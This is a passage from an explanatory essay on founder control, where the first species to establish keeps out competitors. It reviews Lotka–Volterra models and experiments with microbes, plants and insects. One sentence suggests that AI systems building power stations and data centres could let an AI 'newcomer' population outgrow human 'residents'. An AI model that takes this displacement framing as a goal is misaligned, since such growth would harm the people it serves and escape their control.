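Mallet found a subtler difficulty with two butterflies in Ecuador, *Heliconius himera* and *Heliconius erato*. One lives in dry forest and the other in wet, and they replace each other across a strip about five kilometres wide. They are nearly the same size and use the same host plants, so he expected competition coefficients close to 1 and similar carrying capacities. The obvious explanation was that each species breeds faster in its own kind of forest. But a difference in growth rates cannot make either species exclude the other in the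 textbook form of the equations, though it can in the older form, where faster growth also means a larger population.

There is some evidence that carrying capacity (K) rises with the growth rate (r). Kuno used data on three species of rice-feeding leafhopper reared at different temperatures. Temperature changed both r and K, and K rose almost in proportion to r, with a slope of 0.935 on a logarithmic scale. A. J. Hendriks and colleagues combined 128 studies of aquatic species exposed to poisons. When a poison reduced a population's growth rate by some fraction, it tended to reduce the equilibrium population by about the same fraction, with a slope of 0.94. The scatter was wide in both cases, with differences in r accounting for 59% of the variation in K among the leafhoppers and 48% in the poisoning studies.

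A slope near 1 matches the fixed-harm form's prediction. But most of these data come from populations slowed by a poison, and slowing a species' growth by killing its members may not have the opposite effect of speeding it up by adding births. In Mallet's wood with 100 nest boxes, for example, the population settles at 80. Raising the death rate from 0.1 to 0.3 halves both the growth rate, from 0.4 to 0.2, and the population, from 80 to 40. Doubling the birth rate instead more than doubles the growth rate, to 0.9, but raises the population only from 80 to 90, and no birth rate can raise it above 100.

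Suppose a second species of bird arrives, and each resident keeps newcomers out of one and a half boxes. Eighty residents then keep them out of all 100 boxes, so none of the newcomers' young find a home, however many they produce.

Neither form is right for every contest. If residents eat newcomers, poison them or take their food at a rate that does not depend on how fast the newcomers breed, a newcomer that breeds fast enough can more than replace its losses. If residents occupy something that every newborn needs, the harm increases with the number of births, so breeding faster helps little. Predicting whether a fast-breeding newcomer could invade therefore requires knowing how the resident harms it, which cannot be determined from r, K and a competition coefficient measured at a single growth rate.

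### When both species suffer the same losses

Fast reproduction also helps a species replace members it loses to causes other than crowding, such as fire, disease or harvesting. This is true even in the form of the equations where the carrying capacities are fixed.

Suppose each species loses a constant fraction of its members per unit of time, at a rate d. The logistic equation becomes dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − dN, and the population settles at K(1 − d/r) instead of K. It settles lower because it needs a surplus of births to replace these losses, and it has a surplus only when it is below capacity. In 1992 the ecologist Lev Ginzburg objected that this result defied intuition, since most ecologists would expect a culled population to return to the same level, only more slowly. The drop is larger for species that breed slowly. A loss of 1% a year halves the population of a species that can grow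 by 2% a year, but reduces the population by only a twentieth if the species can grow by 20%.

A loss that strikes both species equally therefore thins out a slow resident and hardly touches a fast newcomer. Abreu, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition*, show that the equations with losses have the same form as those without, but with new competition coefficients. If D is the loss rate divided by the resident's intrinsic growth rate, the new value of b is

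b(1 − D)/(1 − D/s)

and a changes by the inverse factor. When s is 1 the losses cancel out. When s is above 1, b falls as the losses increase, and it reaches 1 when

D = (b − 1)/(b − 1/s)

In the example, with b = 1.5 and a newcomer that grows ten times as fast as the resident, the threshold loss rate is 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, of the resident's growth rate. Any higher loss rate ends founder control in the newcomer's favour. If the resident can grow by 2% a year, an extra loss of a little over 0.7% a year is enough. The residents then settle at about 64% of their capacity, which is too few to keep the newcomers from increasing.

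Making the newcomer even faster changes this limit very little. A newcomer twice as fast as the resident can invade from rarity only once losses reach 0.5 of the resident's growth rate. That threshold falls to 0.36 for a newcomer ten times as fast, and to a third for an infinitely fast one. A resident that does more harm to the newcomer is much safer. If b is 3, the threshold for a newcomer ten times as fast is about 0.69.

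The resident becomes vulnerable well before the limit, however. Without losses, a newcomer reproducing ten times as fast would have to arrive at 12.5 times its own carrying capacity to win. At a loss rate of 0.3, founder control still holds, but about 12% of its capacity would be enough.

Shared losses multiply a by the same factor that they divide b by, so the product ab stays constant. Suppose a slow species always beats a fast one when there are no losses. As losses increase, the fast species must eventually win, but what happens at intermediate losses depends on ab. If ab is above 1, intermediate losses create founder control and higher losses end it. If ab is below 1, the two species coexist at intermediate losses.

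### Fast and slow bacteria

Abreu and colleagues tested these predictions with five species of soil bacteria. Every 24 hours, they transferred a small part of each culture to fresh medium and discarded the rest. A dilution factor of 10 means discarding 90% of the cells, so a population has to grow tenfold between transfers to maintain its size. They used six dilution factors, from 10 to a million, and ran the experiments for seven days. They tested all ten pairs, varying the starting proportions to see whether this affected the result.

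At the lowest dilution, the slower grower eliminated the faster one in seven of the ten pairs and coexisted with it in the other three. As dilution increased, the advantage shifted steadily to the faster growers. The slowest species, *Pseudomonas veronii*, eliminated *Enterobacter aerogenes* at a dilution factor of 10, coexisted with it at intermediate factors, and disappeared at 10,000, although it could survive that dilution when grown alone.

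The same slow species also competed against another fast grower, *Pseudomonas citronellolis*. The slow species won at low dilution whatever the starting mixture and lost at high dilution. In between, at a dilution factor of 1,000, there was founder control, and the starting proportions decided the winner. At a factor of 100, the result did not fit the Lotka–Volterra equations. When *P. citronellolis* started as the large majority, the slow species persisted at a low level instead of winning or dying out.

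The experiment supports the claim that losses favour the faster grower. At intermediate dilutions it produced one clear example of founder control, though coexistence was more common. Some of the reversals at the most extreme dilutions are less informative, because *veronii* could not survive the two highest dilution factors even without a competitor. Dilution also differs from simple mortality, since it brings fresh food and can change the amount of oxygen.

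Abreu and colleagues also don't know why slow growers competed so well in crowded cultures. When they grew each species in filtered liquid from another's culture, the liquid from some slow species inhibited some fast ones, which might account for three of the seven victories. The acidity of the cultures was similar for all five species, and the slow growers took longer to start growing after each transfer, which should have been a disadvantage. Slow species may not compete well in general, though Abreu and colleagues cite a similar trade-off between growth and competitive ability in protists and in plants with large seeds.

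*Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment* (Abreu, Andersen Woltz and colleagues, 2020) examined losses that vary from day to day, using the slow-growing *veronii* and the fast-growing *Pseudomonas putida*. *Veronii* won from every starting mixture at a dilution factor of 10, and *putida* did at 10,000. When the researchers alternated between the two factors, they found founder control, with the winner depending on the starting proportions.

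The Lotka–Volterra equations predict this, because in them a varying loss rate has the same outcome as a constant loss rate with the same average. Founder control also occurred at constant intermediate dilutions, and at the higher of these dilutions the fast species could win from a smaller share of the starting mixture. If the averaging holds more widely, a resident that suffers a severe loss every few years is about as vulnerable as one that suffers the same average loss continuously.

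A temporary rise in losses can also have permanent effects. If losses stay above the limit long enough for the newcomers to take over, founder control returns once losses fall, but it now protects the newcomers. A model in *Emergence of alternative states in a synthetic human gut microbial community* (2025) predicted a similar effect in a community of three human gut bacteria. Raising the dilution rate from 0.039 to 0.040 per hour would tip the community into a different mixture, and restoring the old rate would not bring the old mixture back. An experiment reproduced this. In the model, the effect comes from bacteria switching between two modes of behaviour rather than from Lotka–Volterra competition, so it resembles founder control but is not an example of it.

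### When the newcomer's carrying capacity keeps growing

Founder control can also end if the territory becomes able to support more newcomers, even if they breed no faster. AI systems might cause this by building power stations and data centres, for example. Because b is α₂₁K₁/K₂, doubling the newcomer's carrying capacity halves b and doubles a.

If the newcomer's carrying capacity doubles every year and nothing else changes, b falls from 1.5 to 1 in about 0.6 years and from 100 to 1 in about 6.6 years. Each doubling of the harm that residents do delays the end of founder control by only one year. If the newcomer's capacity grows by 3% a year instead, founder control lasts about 14 years when b starts at 1.5 and about 156 years when it starts at 100.

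The resident's protection weakens throughout this period. In the example with yearly doubling and equal growth rates, newcomers at first need a population of 50% of their capacity to displace a full resident population. If their capacity stopped growing after three months, they would need 19% of the capacity they had by then. If it stopped after six months, they would need about 3%, and after seven months almost none. This happens because, as Lequin and colleagues point out, the saddle moves towards the point where only residents are present as b falls towards 1.

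Only the ratio of the two carrying capacities affects b. If the resident's capacity grows as fast as the newcomer's, founder control continues indefinitely. It also continues if the newcomer's capacity levels off before growing by a factor equal to the starting value of b. If b starts at 100, the newcomer's capacity would have to grow a hundredfold to end founder control.

Newcomers that arrive before then must still survive until b falls below 1, and fast reproduction is again a disadvantage if it speeds up their decline as well as their growth. Suppose a small group arrives when b is 100 and their carrying capacity is doubling every year. If their intrinsic growth rate is 2% a year, about 7% of them are left when the decline ends 6.6 years later. If the rate is high enough to multiply their numbers by 2.7 in a year without competition, a thousand newcomers would be gone within a month.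 Newcomers that were supposed to raise the carrying capacity by their own work would die out before they could do so, unless they could live out of the residents' reach.

Once b is below 1, faster reproduction helps the newcomers. A few of them would then increase even in a full territory, and their growth rate would approach its intrinsic value as their capacity rises. With an intrinsic growth rate of 2% a year, a species takes about 350 years to multiply a thousandfold. One that grows a hundred times as fast takes about three and a half years.

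## Which organisms show founder control, and what causes it?

Founder control requires each species to do worse among its rivals than among its own kind. Competition for food alone seldom causes this, because members of the same species usually need the same food at least as much as their rivals do. In most known cases, one species also poisons the other, makes the surroundings unsuitable for it or disrupts its mating, or each uses up what the other needs most. The clearest examples are bacteria and yeasts in the laboratory. Founder control seems to be uncommon among land plants, which ecologists have studied far more.

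### Why sharing one food is not enough

Suppose residents and newcomers live on a single food. Each population grows until it has eaten the food down to the level at which each individual can just replace itself, say 10 grams per square metre for residents and 8 for newcomers. A few newcomers in a territory full of residents will increase, because the 10 grams left there is more than they need. A few residents in a territory full of newcomers will dwindle, because only 8 grams are left, so the newcomers win whichever group is more common at the start.

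For founder control, each species, once established, would have to leave too little food for the other to invade. This is impossible, because each would have to reduce the food to a lower level than the other does. The species that can live on less food wins, even if it breeds more slowly or has a smaller carrying capacity.

Founder control becomes possible if both species need the same two nutrients. Suppose an empty territory holds 10 units each of nitrogen and phosphorus. Residents need at least 4 units of phosphorus but only 2 of nitrogen, and newcomers need the reverse. Each species also consumes more of the nutrient the other needs most, so residents take 7 units of nitrogen for every 6 of phosphorus, and newcomers do the opposite. Residents alone multiply until phosphorus falls to 4, and by then nitrogen has fallen to 3, which is too little for newcomers. By the same arithmetic, a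 territory full of newcomers has too little phosphorus for residents, so whichever species fills the territory first keeps it.

If each species instead took 7 units of the nutrient it needs most for every 6 of the other, residents would leave about 4.9 units of nitrogen, which is enough for newcomers to live on. The two species would then coexist.

*Modeling microbial metabolic trade-offs in a chemostat* describes a similar pair of model species. Each divides a fixed capacity between importing two nutrients and creates conditions in which the other species cannot grow. *Multistability and regime shifts in microbial communities explained by competition* (2019) extends the idea to many species and finds that a balanced nutrient supply makes alternative stable outcomes more likely. The same is true in the two-species example. If the nitrogen supply doubles to 20 units, phosphorus limits both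 species, and newcomers always win because they need less of it.

Most work on this mechanism is theoretical, but Grainger and colleagues cite earlier research that found a common species had an advantage because it consumed the resource its competitor lacked most.

### Toxins that spare the producer's relatives

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make colicins, proteins that kill closely related bacteria. *The Weak Shall Inherit* explains that the gene for a colicin lies close to a gene for immunity to it, so a producer's descendants inherit both. A producer can therefore do great harm to a sensitive strain but almost none to its own.

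That accounts for one of the two coefficients. The sensitive strain has no toxin, but it also doesn't use resources to make one. When producers are rare, there is too little colicin to matter, and the sensitive cells outgrow them. Founder control can therefore arise when only one strain makes a toxin and the other is slightly better at competing for food.

In 1981 Lin Chao and Bruce Levin tested how common the producers had to be to win. In shaken broth, where the cells and the toxin mix freely, producers won only if they started above a certain share of the population. *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance evolution* puts that share at about 10%, although Chao and Levin's abstract gives 2%. On agar, where cells stay close to their relatives, producers could invade from a share of 0.1%.

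Even the higher threshold, 10%, gives an established sensitive strain little protection. If both strains grew equally fast and had the same carrying capacity, b − 1 would be only a ninth of a − 1 at that threshold, and about a forty-ninth at 2%.

Agar helps rare producers for two reasons. The toxin reaches a higher concentration around a cluster of producers than it would in broth. Killing a sensitive cell also frees food nearby, where the producer's relatives can use it, as *Temperate Bacterial Viruses as Double-Edged Swords in Bacterial Warfare* points out. In broth, that food goes equally to all surviving cells, including the sensitive ones. But separation can also protect sensitive cells. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* notes that if each strain grows in its own patch, the killing may occur only where the patches meet.

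### How often antibiotic producers exclude one another

Colicin experiments usually begin with a pair of strains already known to be antagonistic. Wright and Vetsigian (2016), in *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria*, instead tested every pairing of 18 strains of soil bacteria, nearly all *Streptomyces*, a genus known for making antibiotics. ("Bistability" is the microbiologists' term for two stable outcomes.) Thirteen strains came from a single soil sample.

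Wright and Vetsigian took a resident strain at its equilibrium density and added about 100 cells of a second strain, usually less than 0.1% of the resident's number. The mixture grew for 12 days in a thin layer of agar. They then collected the spores and used a fiftieth of them to start the next round, for three rounds in total. They counted an invasion as successful if the second strain reached at least 1% of the total.

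Of the 153 possible pairs among the 18 strains, 63 (41%) showed evidence of founder control, because neither strain could invade the other. In seven pairs, each strain could invade the other, and both were still present at the end. In the other 83, the same strain won regardless of which one started as the invader. Six strains tied for first in the overall ranking, and none of the six could invade any of the others. Growth rate explained only about 17% of the variation in rank, which fits the earlier result that growth rate alone does not determine which strain wins.

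Antibiotics were part of the explanation in this experiment. Founder control appeared in 51% of the pairs with inhibition and 34% of those without. Strains almost never invaded a rival that inhibited them. But the inhibitors were also worse at invading than other strains of similar rank, perhaps because a few arriving cells use up resources making an antibiotic without making enough of it to clear any space.

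This seems to conflict with the finding that colicin producers could invade on agar when rare. The difference may come from the method, because Wright and Vetsigian mixed the spores at the start of every round, which broke up any clusters.

The test behind the 41% figure would have recorded a slowly increasing strain as a failure, even if it might have reached 1% after more than three rounds. Such cases were probably few, because successful invaders had usually almost replaced the resident within one or two rounds. The results were also repeatable, with only one discrepancy in 32 repeated contests. A bigger problem is that *Streptomyces* make unusually large numbers of antibiotics, so the figure is a poor guide to how often other bacteria exclude one another in this way. A third of the pairs without visible inhibition also showed founder control, so either something besides antibiotics caused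 it or some inhibition was too weak to see.

### Changing the surroundings

A species can also exclude its rivals by changing the environment in its own favor. Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, grew 119 soil bacteria in a medium containing glucose and urea, and nearly all changed its acidity. They chose species from a strain library to test how such changes affect competition. *Lactobacillus plantarum* produces lactic acid and grows best in acid. *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* breaks urea down into ammonia, which makes the medium alkaline, and it grows best in alkaline conditions.

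Ratzke and Gore grew the two species together and transferred a hundredth of the culture to fresh medium each day. Whichever species was more abundant at the start drove the other extinct. When they left out the glucose and urea, so that neither species could change the acidity much, the two coexisted. This is good evidence that the changes in acidity caused the founder control.

Competition coefficients depend on the environment as well as the pair of species. The same two species had coefficients above 1 in one medium and below 1 in another. In Ratzke and Gore's model, the winner depends on the starting acidity as well as the starting numbers, so a minority could win if something else had first shifted the acidity in its favour. The Lotka–Volterra equations exclude this possibility because their only variables are the numbers of each species.

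A species can harm itself by changing its environment. *Pseudomonas veronii*, the slow grower in the dilution experiments described earlier, prefers acid but makes its medium alkaline. It wiped itself out when grown alone in a weakly buffered medium. *Serratia marcescens* tolerates alkaline conditions better but produces acid. With some buffering, *Serratia* could keep *veronii* alive by offsetting the change that would have killed it. Ratzke and Gore picked one species for each combination of effect and preference, so their experiments show what each combination can do but not how common it is.

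Plants can alter their surroundings too. Fukami, Mordecai and Ostling (2016), in *A framework for priority effects*, give the example of fire-dependent and fire-sensitive vegetation. Fire-dependent plants drop dry litter, which helps fires spread. Fire-sensitive plants keep the ground shaded and moist, which suppresses fires. Each kind therefore maintains the conditions in which it does better than the other.

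Plants change the microbes in the soil and, through their dead leaves, its nutrients. *Incorporating the soil environment and microbial community into plant competition theory* shows that models of both processes produce the same four outcomes as Lotka–Volterra competition, including founder control. Soil microbes can favour either founder control or coexistence. If a plant accumulates its own diseases in the soil, it harms its own seedlings more than its rivals', which favours coexistence.

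### When the rarer species cannot find mates

Suppose males of two species court females of both species indiscriminately, and a female loses offspring by mating with the wrong kind. If newcomers make up 1% of the population, 99% of the males that a newcomer female meets are residents, while a resident female almost never meets a newcomer male. Females of whichever species is rarer therefore lose more offspring on average, even if the two species eat entirely different food.

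Male seed beetles of the species *Callosobruchus chinensis* have genital spines that injure females of the related species *Callosobruchus maculatus* and reduce the number of eggs they lay. According to *Does past evolutionary history under different mating regimes influence the demographic dynamics*, earlier experiments found that, for at least one combination of strains, *chinensis* could eliminate *maculatus* within a few generations because of mating rather than competition for food among the larvae. Founder control would also require *maculatus* to exclude *chinensis* when *maculatus* starts with the advantage.

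The effect can be hard to detect when both species start equally common. *Demographic consequences of reproductive interference in multi-species communities* reports experiments on *Caenorhabditis* worms in which the species started at similar numbers and interference affected population growth in only some treatments. Starting with one species much more common than the other would have been a stronger test.

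*A generalized population dynamics model for reproductive interference with absolute density dependence* (Kyogoku and Sota, 2017) identifies a limit to this mechanism. Earlier models assumed that the harm depends only on the proportions of the two species. But males have to meet females to harass them, and they meet less often when both species are scarce. With this included, the model can produce stable coexistence even though the species interfere with each other's mating.

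The marine midge *Clunio marinus* is a less obvious case of founder control, because its genetic strains differ in when they emerge as adults and so might be expected to coexist easily. The larvae live on the seabed, and the adults survive for only a few hours, in which they have to mate and lay eggs while an especially low tide exposes the algae. Such tides come around the new moon and the full moon. Some strains emerge at one of these, and others at both.

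*Temporal niche differentiation often leads to priority effects rather than coexistence* (Ekrem, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) models three strains. Two emerge every four weeks, at opposite phases of the moon, and the third emerges every two weeks. When two strains emerge on the same tide, members of the rarer one mostly meet partners from the other strain. Their hybrid offspring inherit timing that makes them emerge when the tide is too high or few mates are around. Members of a rare strain may also struggle to find any mate in the few hours available.

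Ekrem and colleagues varied how harmful hybridising was, how hard it was to find mates, and the trade-off between growing larger and the risk of staying longer in the water. Most combinations favoured whichever strain was already common. The main exception was a version in which larvae switch to a different food as they age. A well-timed switch makes larvae compete mainly with their own strain, so the strains can coexist.

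These results come from a model, and they do not fit well with nature, where different strains of midge appear to coexist. Ekrem and colleagues did not know what larvae of different ages eat, or exactly which genes control their timing. Either real larvae change their food in the way the exception requires, or the model leaves out something that keeps rare strains alive. This case is better evidence that founder control can occur despite separate schedules than that it occurs in this species.

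### Species that do badly when rare

In all these mechanisms, each species harms the other. But Lopes, Amor and Gore (2024), in *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability*, observed founder control in microbes that often help one another.

Lopes and colleagues worked with five bacteria and a yeast that live in the human respiratory tract. Each of four species took over completely in all six replicates when it started at 95% of the mixture and the other five at 1% each. The researchers then tested these four in pairs, with each species in turn starting at 99% and the other at 1%. All six pairs showed founder control, and the rare species usually disappeared within one or two days.

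Mutual poisoning was an obvious possible cause, so researchers tested for it by filtering the cells out of old cultures and growing each species in the liquid the others had left behind. Liquid from *Moraxella catarrhalis* strongly inhibited the other three species, but liquid from those three mostly helped their competitors grow.

The better explanation was that three of the four species grow poorly when they are scarce, which ecologists call an Allee effect. *Staphylococcus aureus* and *Staphylococcus epidermidis* grow slowly at low density. *Moraxella*, grown alone, dies out below about 100,000 cells per millilitre. A scarce species with an Allee effect may lose to an established rival that would hardly have affected it at higher numbers. Adding the amino acid glutamate removed the Allee effect in the two *Staphylococcus* species and reduced it in *Moraxella*. It also made founder control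 less common among the pairs, as expected if the Allee effect was causing it.

When its competitors were present, *Moraxella* could grow from below the survival threshold measured in isolation, so that threshold can't be the whole reason it failed to invade them.

These microbes fit the general definition of founder control given earlier, but the Lotka–Volterra condition describes them less well. They help their own kind when numbers are low, whereas the equations assume that every additional member of a species makes growth harder for the rest. An arriving group with an Allee effect might also overcome founder control in a different way, by staying close together or getting supplies from elsewhere, without doing any more harm to the residents.

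Lopes and colleagues tested these four species in pairs because each had already shown that it could exclude all the others, so we can't infer how common founder control is from finding it in all six pairs.

### Could the newcomers simply be starving?

An experiment can appear to show founder control when the first species has just eaten all the food. Suppose a researcher puts one microbe in a closed tube and adds another two days later. If no food is left, the second microbe fails whatever the competition coefficients are. If the researcher reverses the order, the other microbe fails for the same reason. But if food had kept arriving, as it does in most natural habitats, the same species might have displaced the other regardless of which was added first.

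*Priority effects shape the structure of infant-type Bifidobacterium communities* describes tests in which pairs of gut bacteria grew on the sugars in human milk. The second species was added 12 hours after the first, and each test ended after 24 hours. The sugars ran out in most of the tests. Arrival order clearly affected the results, which is enough to count as a priority effect under the paper's definition. But the results cannot show whether the later species would have lost if the competition had continued.

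The same objection applies to the nectar yeasts described earlier. Grainger and colleagues grew each yeast alone for 48 hours in a tiny well of artificial nectar, added a second, and counted both after another 48 hours. They had eight replicates of each treatment. To measure how sensitive a yeast was to its competitor, they divided the drop in its growth rate by its growth rate when alone. A score above 1 means the yeast declined after arriving. A yeast that found no food and stopped growing would score exactly 1, so a few deaths from hunger would be enough to raise its score above 1. If this happened to both yeasts in a pair, they would seem to show founder control.

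Grainger and colleagues replaced 2 of the 9 microlitres of nectar each day so that the later arrival always had some fresh food to compete for. In a separate experiment they added concentrated amino acids, the nutrient in shortest supply, and most cases of founder control persisted. The populations of the first species were also stable or still growing when the second arrived, which would be surprising if the food had run out.

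These checks make starvation an unlikely explanation for most of the 13 cases, but perhaps not all, since the extra amino acids did reverse a few. The cause of founder control in the yeasts remains unknown. The yeasts barely changed the nectar's sugar or acidity. Grainger and colleagues suggest that the yeasts may use different amino acids, or that some make toxins.

The four yeasts also had a strict ranking that no combination of sugar and acidity overturned. A weaker yeast could sometimes keep out a stronger one but could never invade its territory. Fukami and colleagues suggest that dry soil may affect riverbank plants much as high sugar affected the yeasts. In greenhouse and field experiments by Judith Sarneel and others, arrival order mattered more in dry soil than in wet. Drought may hold back all the species about equally, so a mild advantage from being common is enough to decide the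 winner.

### How common is founder control?

Arrival order affects many species, but founder control explains only some of these effects. Zou and Rudolf collected 268 experiments on priority effects and found that most did not meet the conditions of the Lotka–Volterra model. In 109 of the 257 studies whose length they could compare with generation time, the experiment lasted no more than one generation, which is usually too short for the early species to multiply before the other arrives.

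Early arrivals often win such contests because they have had time to grow or claim a place. Coral reef fish become more aggressive towards latecomers, and young dragonflies that hatch early are large enough to eat those that hatch late. In *Tribolium* flour beetles, the genus that Park studied, *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* found that whichever of two species arrived first reached the larger population. This may not be founder control, because *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations* found that arrival time changed the competition coefficients themselves. Older larvae probably eat more, and they may eat the latecomers' eggs.

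Arrival order can favour coexistence. *Order of arrival promotes coexistence via spatial niche preemption* tested two species of spider mite on tomato plants over two generations, found no priority effects, and predicted coexistence if the weaker competitor arrived first.

Plants provide the largest body of direct measurements. For *Competition and coexistence in plant communities*, Adler, Smull and colleagues screened more than 5,400 publications and found 39 studies that had estimated competition within and between species of land plants. In about two-thirds of the pairs, plants harmed both their own species and the other. Among these pairs, competition within species was on average four to five times as strong as competition between species. In nearly all the remaining pairs, plants competed with their own species and helped the other. Founder control requires competition between species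 to be stronger than competition within them, so the average plant pair is far from meeting this condition.

An average can hide a minority of exceptions, and some features of the data may exaggerate the gap. The gap was smaller in experiments than in observations of natural variation, and smaller in greenhouses than in the field. Adler and colleagues warn that observational studies can overestimate competition within species for statistical reasons. They add that short experiments can underestimate it, because they leave little time for soil diseases to build up around a species.

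Grainger and colleagues found that earlier tests of coexistence theory, which covered a wider range of organisms, had reported destabilising differences in an average of 17% of interactions. Founder control was probably less common than that in those studies, because fitness differences can outweigh destabilising ones, as they often did among the yeasts.

Researchers usually dropped pairs of species with destabilising differences from later analysis because they wanted to know whether species coexist or one always wins. As a result, the literature contains many possible cases of founder control that nobody followed up.

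Any overall figure also depends on which organisms were studied. Buche, Spaak and colleagues (2022), in *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*, gathered measurements for 1,018 pairs of species and could analyse 953 of them. Land plants made up about 70% of the collection, and bacteria and yeasts about 13%. The only yeast study was by Grainger and colleagues. A percentage calculated from a collection like this mostly describes plants, while the strongest evidence for founder control comes from microbes.

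Many of the underlying classifications are also uncertain. Field researchers usually estimate birth rates, survival and competition over a few seasons and calculate the eventual outcome, rather than watching one plant species exclude another. Armitage (2024) reanalysed a study that had predicted how changes in rainfall would alter coexistence among plants, and found fairly weak support for most of the predicted changes after allowing for error in the estimates. A pair of species near the boundary between founder control and one species always winning could easily be misclassified.

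Surveys of species that live side by side are also likely to miss founder control, because one of the two species should already have disappeared wherever it occurs. For example, no pair of nectar yeasts in the experiment could coexist in a single kind of nectar, yet all four strains are common in flowers at the Californian reserve where the researchers collected them. If the first yeast to reach a flower often keeps the others out, counting yeasts flower by flower would reveal few pairs in competition, while pooling the counts would show four species apparently living together.

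## Can chance, space or deliberate attack overturn an established population?

Chance, space and deliberate attack can each overturn an established population, under different conditions. Chance seldom overturns a population of more than a few thousand unless the contest is already close. Space is a greater danger to the resident, because newcomers that are stronger competitors need to win only one large enough area to spread from. A minority can win by deliberate attack if it loses few of its own members for each opponent it kills.

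### Births and deaths at random

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the same starting numbers always produce the same winner. Real births and deaths happen one at a time and partly by chance, so the two species' numbers can drift across the separatrix, the line between starting numbers from which one species wins and those from which the other does.

Függer, Nowak and Rybicki (2024), in *Majority consensus thresholds in competitive Lotka–Volterra populations*, asked how large an initial lead makes a species nearly certain to win. They were interested in engineered bacteria that could indicate which of two strains had started out more common. The two species in their model breed, die and fight at the same rates, so the one that starts out larger would always win if chance played no part. They count a win as nearly certain if that species loses with probability at most 1/n, where n is the total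 starting population.

The lead an established population needs to withstand attack depends on whether attackers survive the encounter. Some bacteria burst to release their toxin, so attacker and victim both die. In that case a lead of order (log n)² is enough, but one of order √(log n) is not. Other bacteria secrete a toxin or puncture their neighbours and survive, and the lead must then be much larger, between order √n and order √(n log n).

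A contest between 520 members of one species and 480 of another, with no births and no deaths except in fights between them, shows why. If both fighters die in every fight, the lead stays at 40, so the larger side always wins with 40 survivors. If only one fighter dies, each equally likely, the lead changes at random and the larger side wins only about 90% of the time. Births and ordinary deaths add some randomness in both cases, but Függer and colleagues prove that they add little when both fighters die.

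After n coin tosses, the lead has typically changed by about √n, which is a smaller share of a larger population. In the coin-toss contest with a total population of 100, the larger side has to start ahead by about 62 to 38 to be nearly certain of winning. With a population of a million, it needs only about 502,400 to 497,600.

These proofs assume that members of the same species do not fight one another at all. Függer and colleagues also show that if fighting within species is as strong as fighting between them (a and b both equal 1), a lead no longer tends to grow. Each species' chance of winning equals its starting share, so one that starts with 95% of the population still loses one time in 20. Függer and colleagues do not establish how weak the fighting within species has to be before a small lead is enough.

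*Fixation in the stochastic Lotka-Volterra model with small fitness trade-offs* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) gives an approximate formula for the chance of winning when the competition coefficients a and b are slightly above 1. For its main example, with about 100 individuals and coefficients of about 1.1, the formula gives newcomers that start with 20% of the population a 9% chance of winning if the species are otherwise identical. A single newcomer among 99 residents has a chance of about 0.2%. With the same coefficients and 1,000 individuals, newcomers starting at 20% win only about once in 26,000 contests. Even when founder control is weak, then, newcomers are unlikely to displace a population in the thousands by chance.

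A small group can improve its odds by changing how it competes. Young and Belmonte modelled a species that harms its rival less in exchange for growing faster. In one example, this trade raises the species' chance of winning from 3% to nearly 6% if it starts at 10% of the population, but lowers it from 97% to 94% if it starts at 90%. They compare this with the gut bacterium *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which maintains a fast-growing harmless form. As its numbers grow, more of these cells switch to a slower-growing virulent form that triggers a host immune response, which clears away competing bacteria.

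### Where two territories meet

So far we have assumed that every individual is equally likely to meet every other. In a large territory, most encounters are local, so newcomers can be the majority in one valley even when they are a tiny minority overall. The outcome then depends on what happens at the front, the zone where land full of residents meets land full of newcomers.

If the two species breed and move around equally fast, the front advances into the land of whichever species suffers more from the other. In the running example, with a = 2 and b = 1.5, it advances into the residents' land, however much they hold. In a well-mixed territory, the newcomers would have to start at more than half of their own capacity, so the number needed would grow with the size of the territory. With local encounters, the number needed to start a spreading front doesn't depend on the territory's size.

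If b is greater than a, the front instead moves into the newcomers' land, and the residents can regain lost territory.

A foothold that is too small still fails. At the edge of a circular foothold, each newcomer has more residents than newcomers around it, and the newcomers who move outwards spread over a larger and larger ring. Lequin and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. If a straight front would advance at speed c, the edge of a circle of radius R advances at about

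c − D/R

where D measures how quickly individuals wander from their birthplaces. The edge stands still at the critical radius D/c, retreats if the foothold is smaller, and advances if it is larger. If a straight front would move at 100 metres a year and D is 20 square kilometres a year, the critical radius is 200 kilometres. A foothold with a radius of 100 kilometres would at first shrink by about 100 metres a year, and one of 400 kilometres would grow by about 50. The formula works best when the foothold is much wider than the front.

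Lequin and colleagues cite experiments with engineered yeast strains in which a foothold likewise had to exceed a critical radius. A threshold exists even on a line, where an edge cannot curve. *On a reaction-diffusion system modeling strong competition between two mosquito populations* (2025) cites a proof, for a simpler equation with two stable outcomes, that an invader dies out if the stretch it starts in is too short and spreads if it is longer.

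Chance matters more here than in a well-mixed territory because a foothold may contain few individuals. A foothold smaller than the critical radius can grow past it by chance, but Lequin and colleagues find that this becomes much less likely as competition gets stronger. Where the species mix, they harm each other so much that the total population falls well below capacity, and this depleted strip slows the front. For a foothold about as wide as the front, the logarithm of the probability of success is roughly proportional to −(a + b − 2)/(a − b).

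In the example, that ratio is 3. Raising a to 2.75 and b to 2.25 keeps the newcomer's advantage, a − b, at 0.5 but doubles the ratio to 6. A chance of 1 in 100 would then fall to about 1 in 10,000. Fierce competition therefore gives a resident some safety even when the newcomer is equally fierce, but only until a foothold passes the critical size.

### What mobility adds

It is hard to guess whether a species gains by staying together or by spreading out. A concentrated population should be able to overwhelm scattered intruders, but migrants from a mobile population keep entering the other species' territory and harming its members, even if most of the migrants die.

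Girardin and Nadin (2015), in *Travelling waves for diffusive and strongly competitive systems*, found that mobility wins when competition is so intense that the two species hardly overlap. They called the result "Unity is not strength". Let d be the newcomer's mobility divided by the resident's, and s the growth ratio, as before. In the notation used here, the newcomers advance if

d > s(b/a)²

If b is three-quarters of a, as in the example, and newcomers breed as fast as residents, the newcomers advance even if they are only 60% as mobile. This result is exact only in the limit where a and b are both very large.

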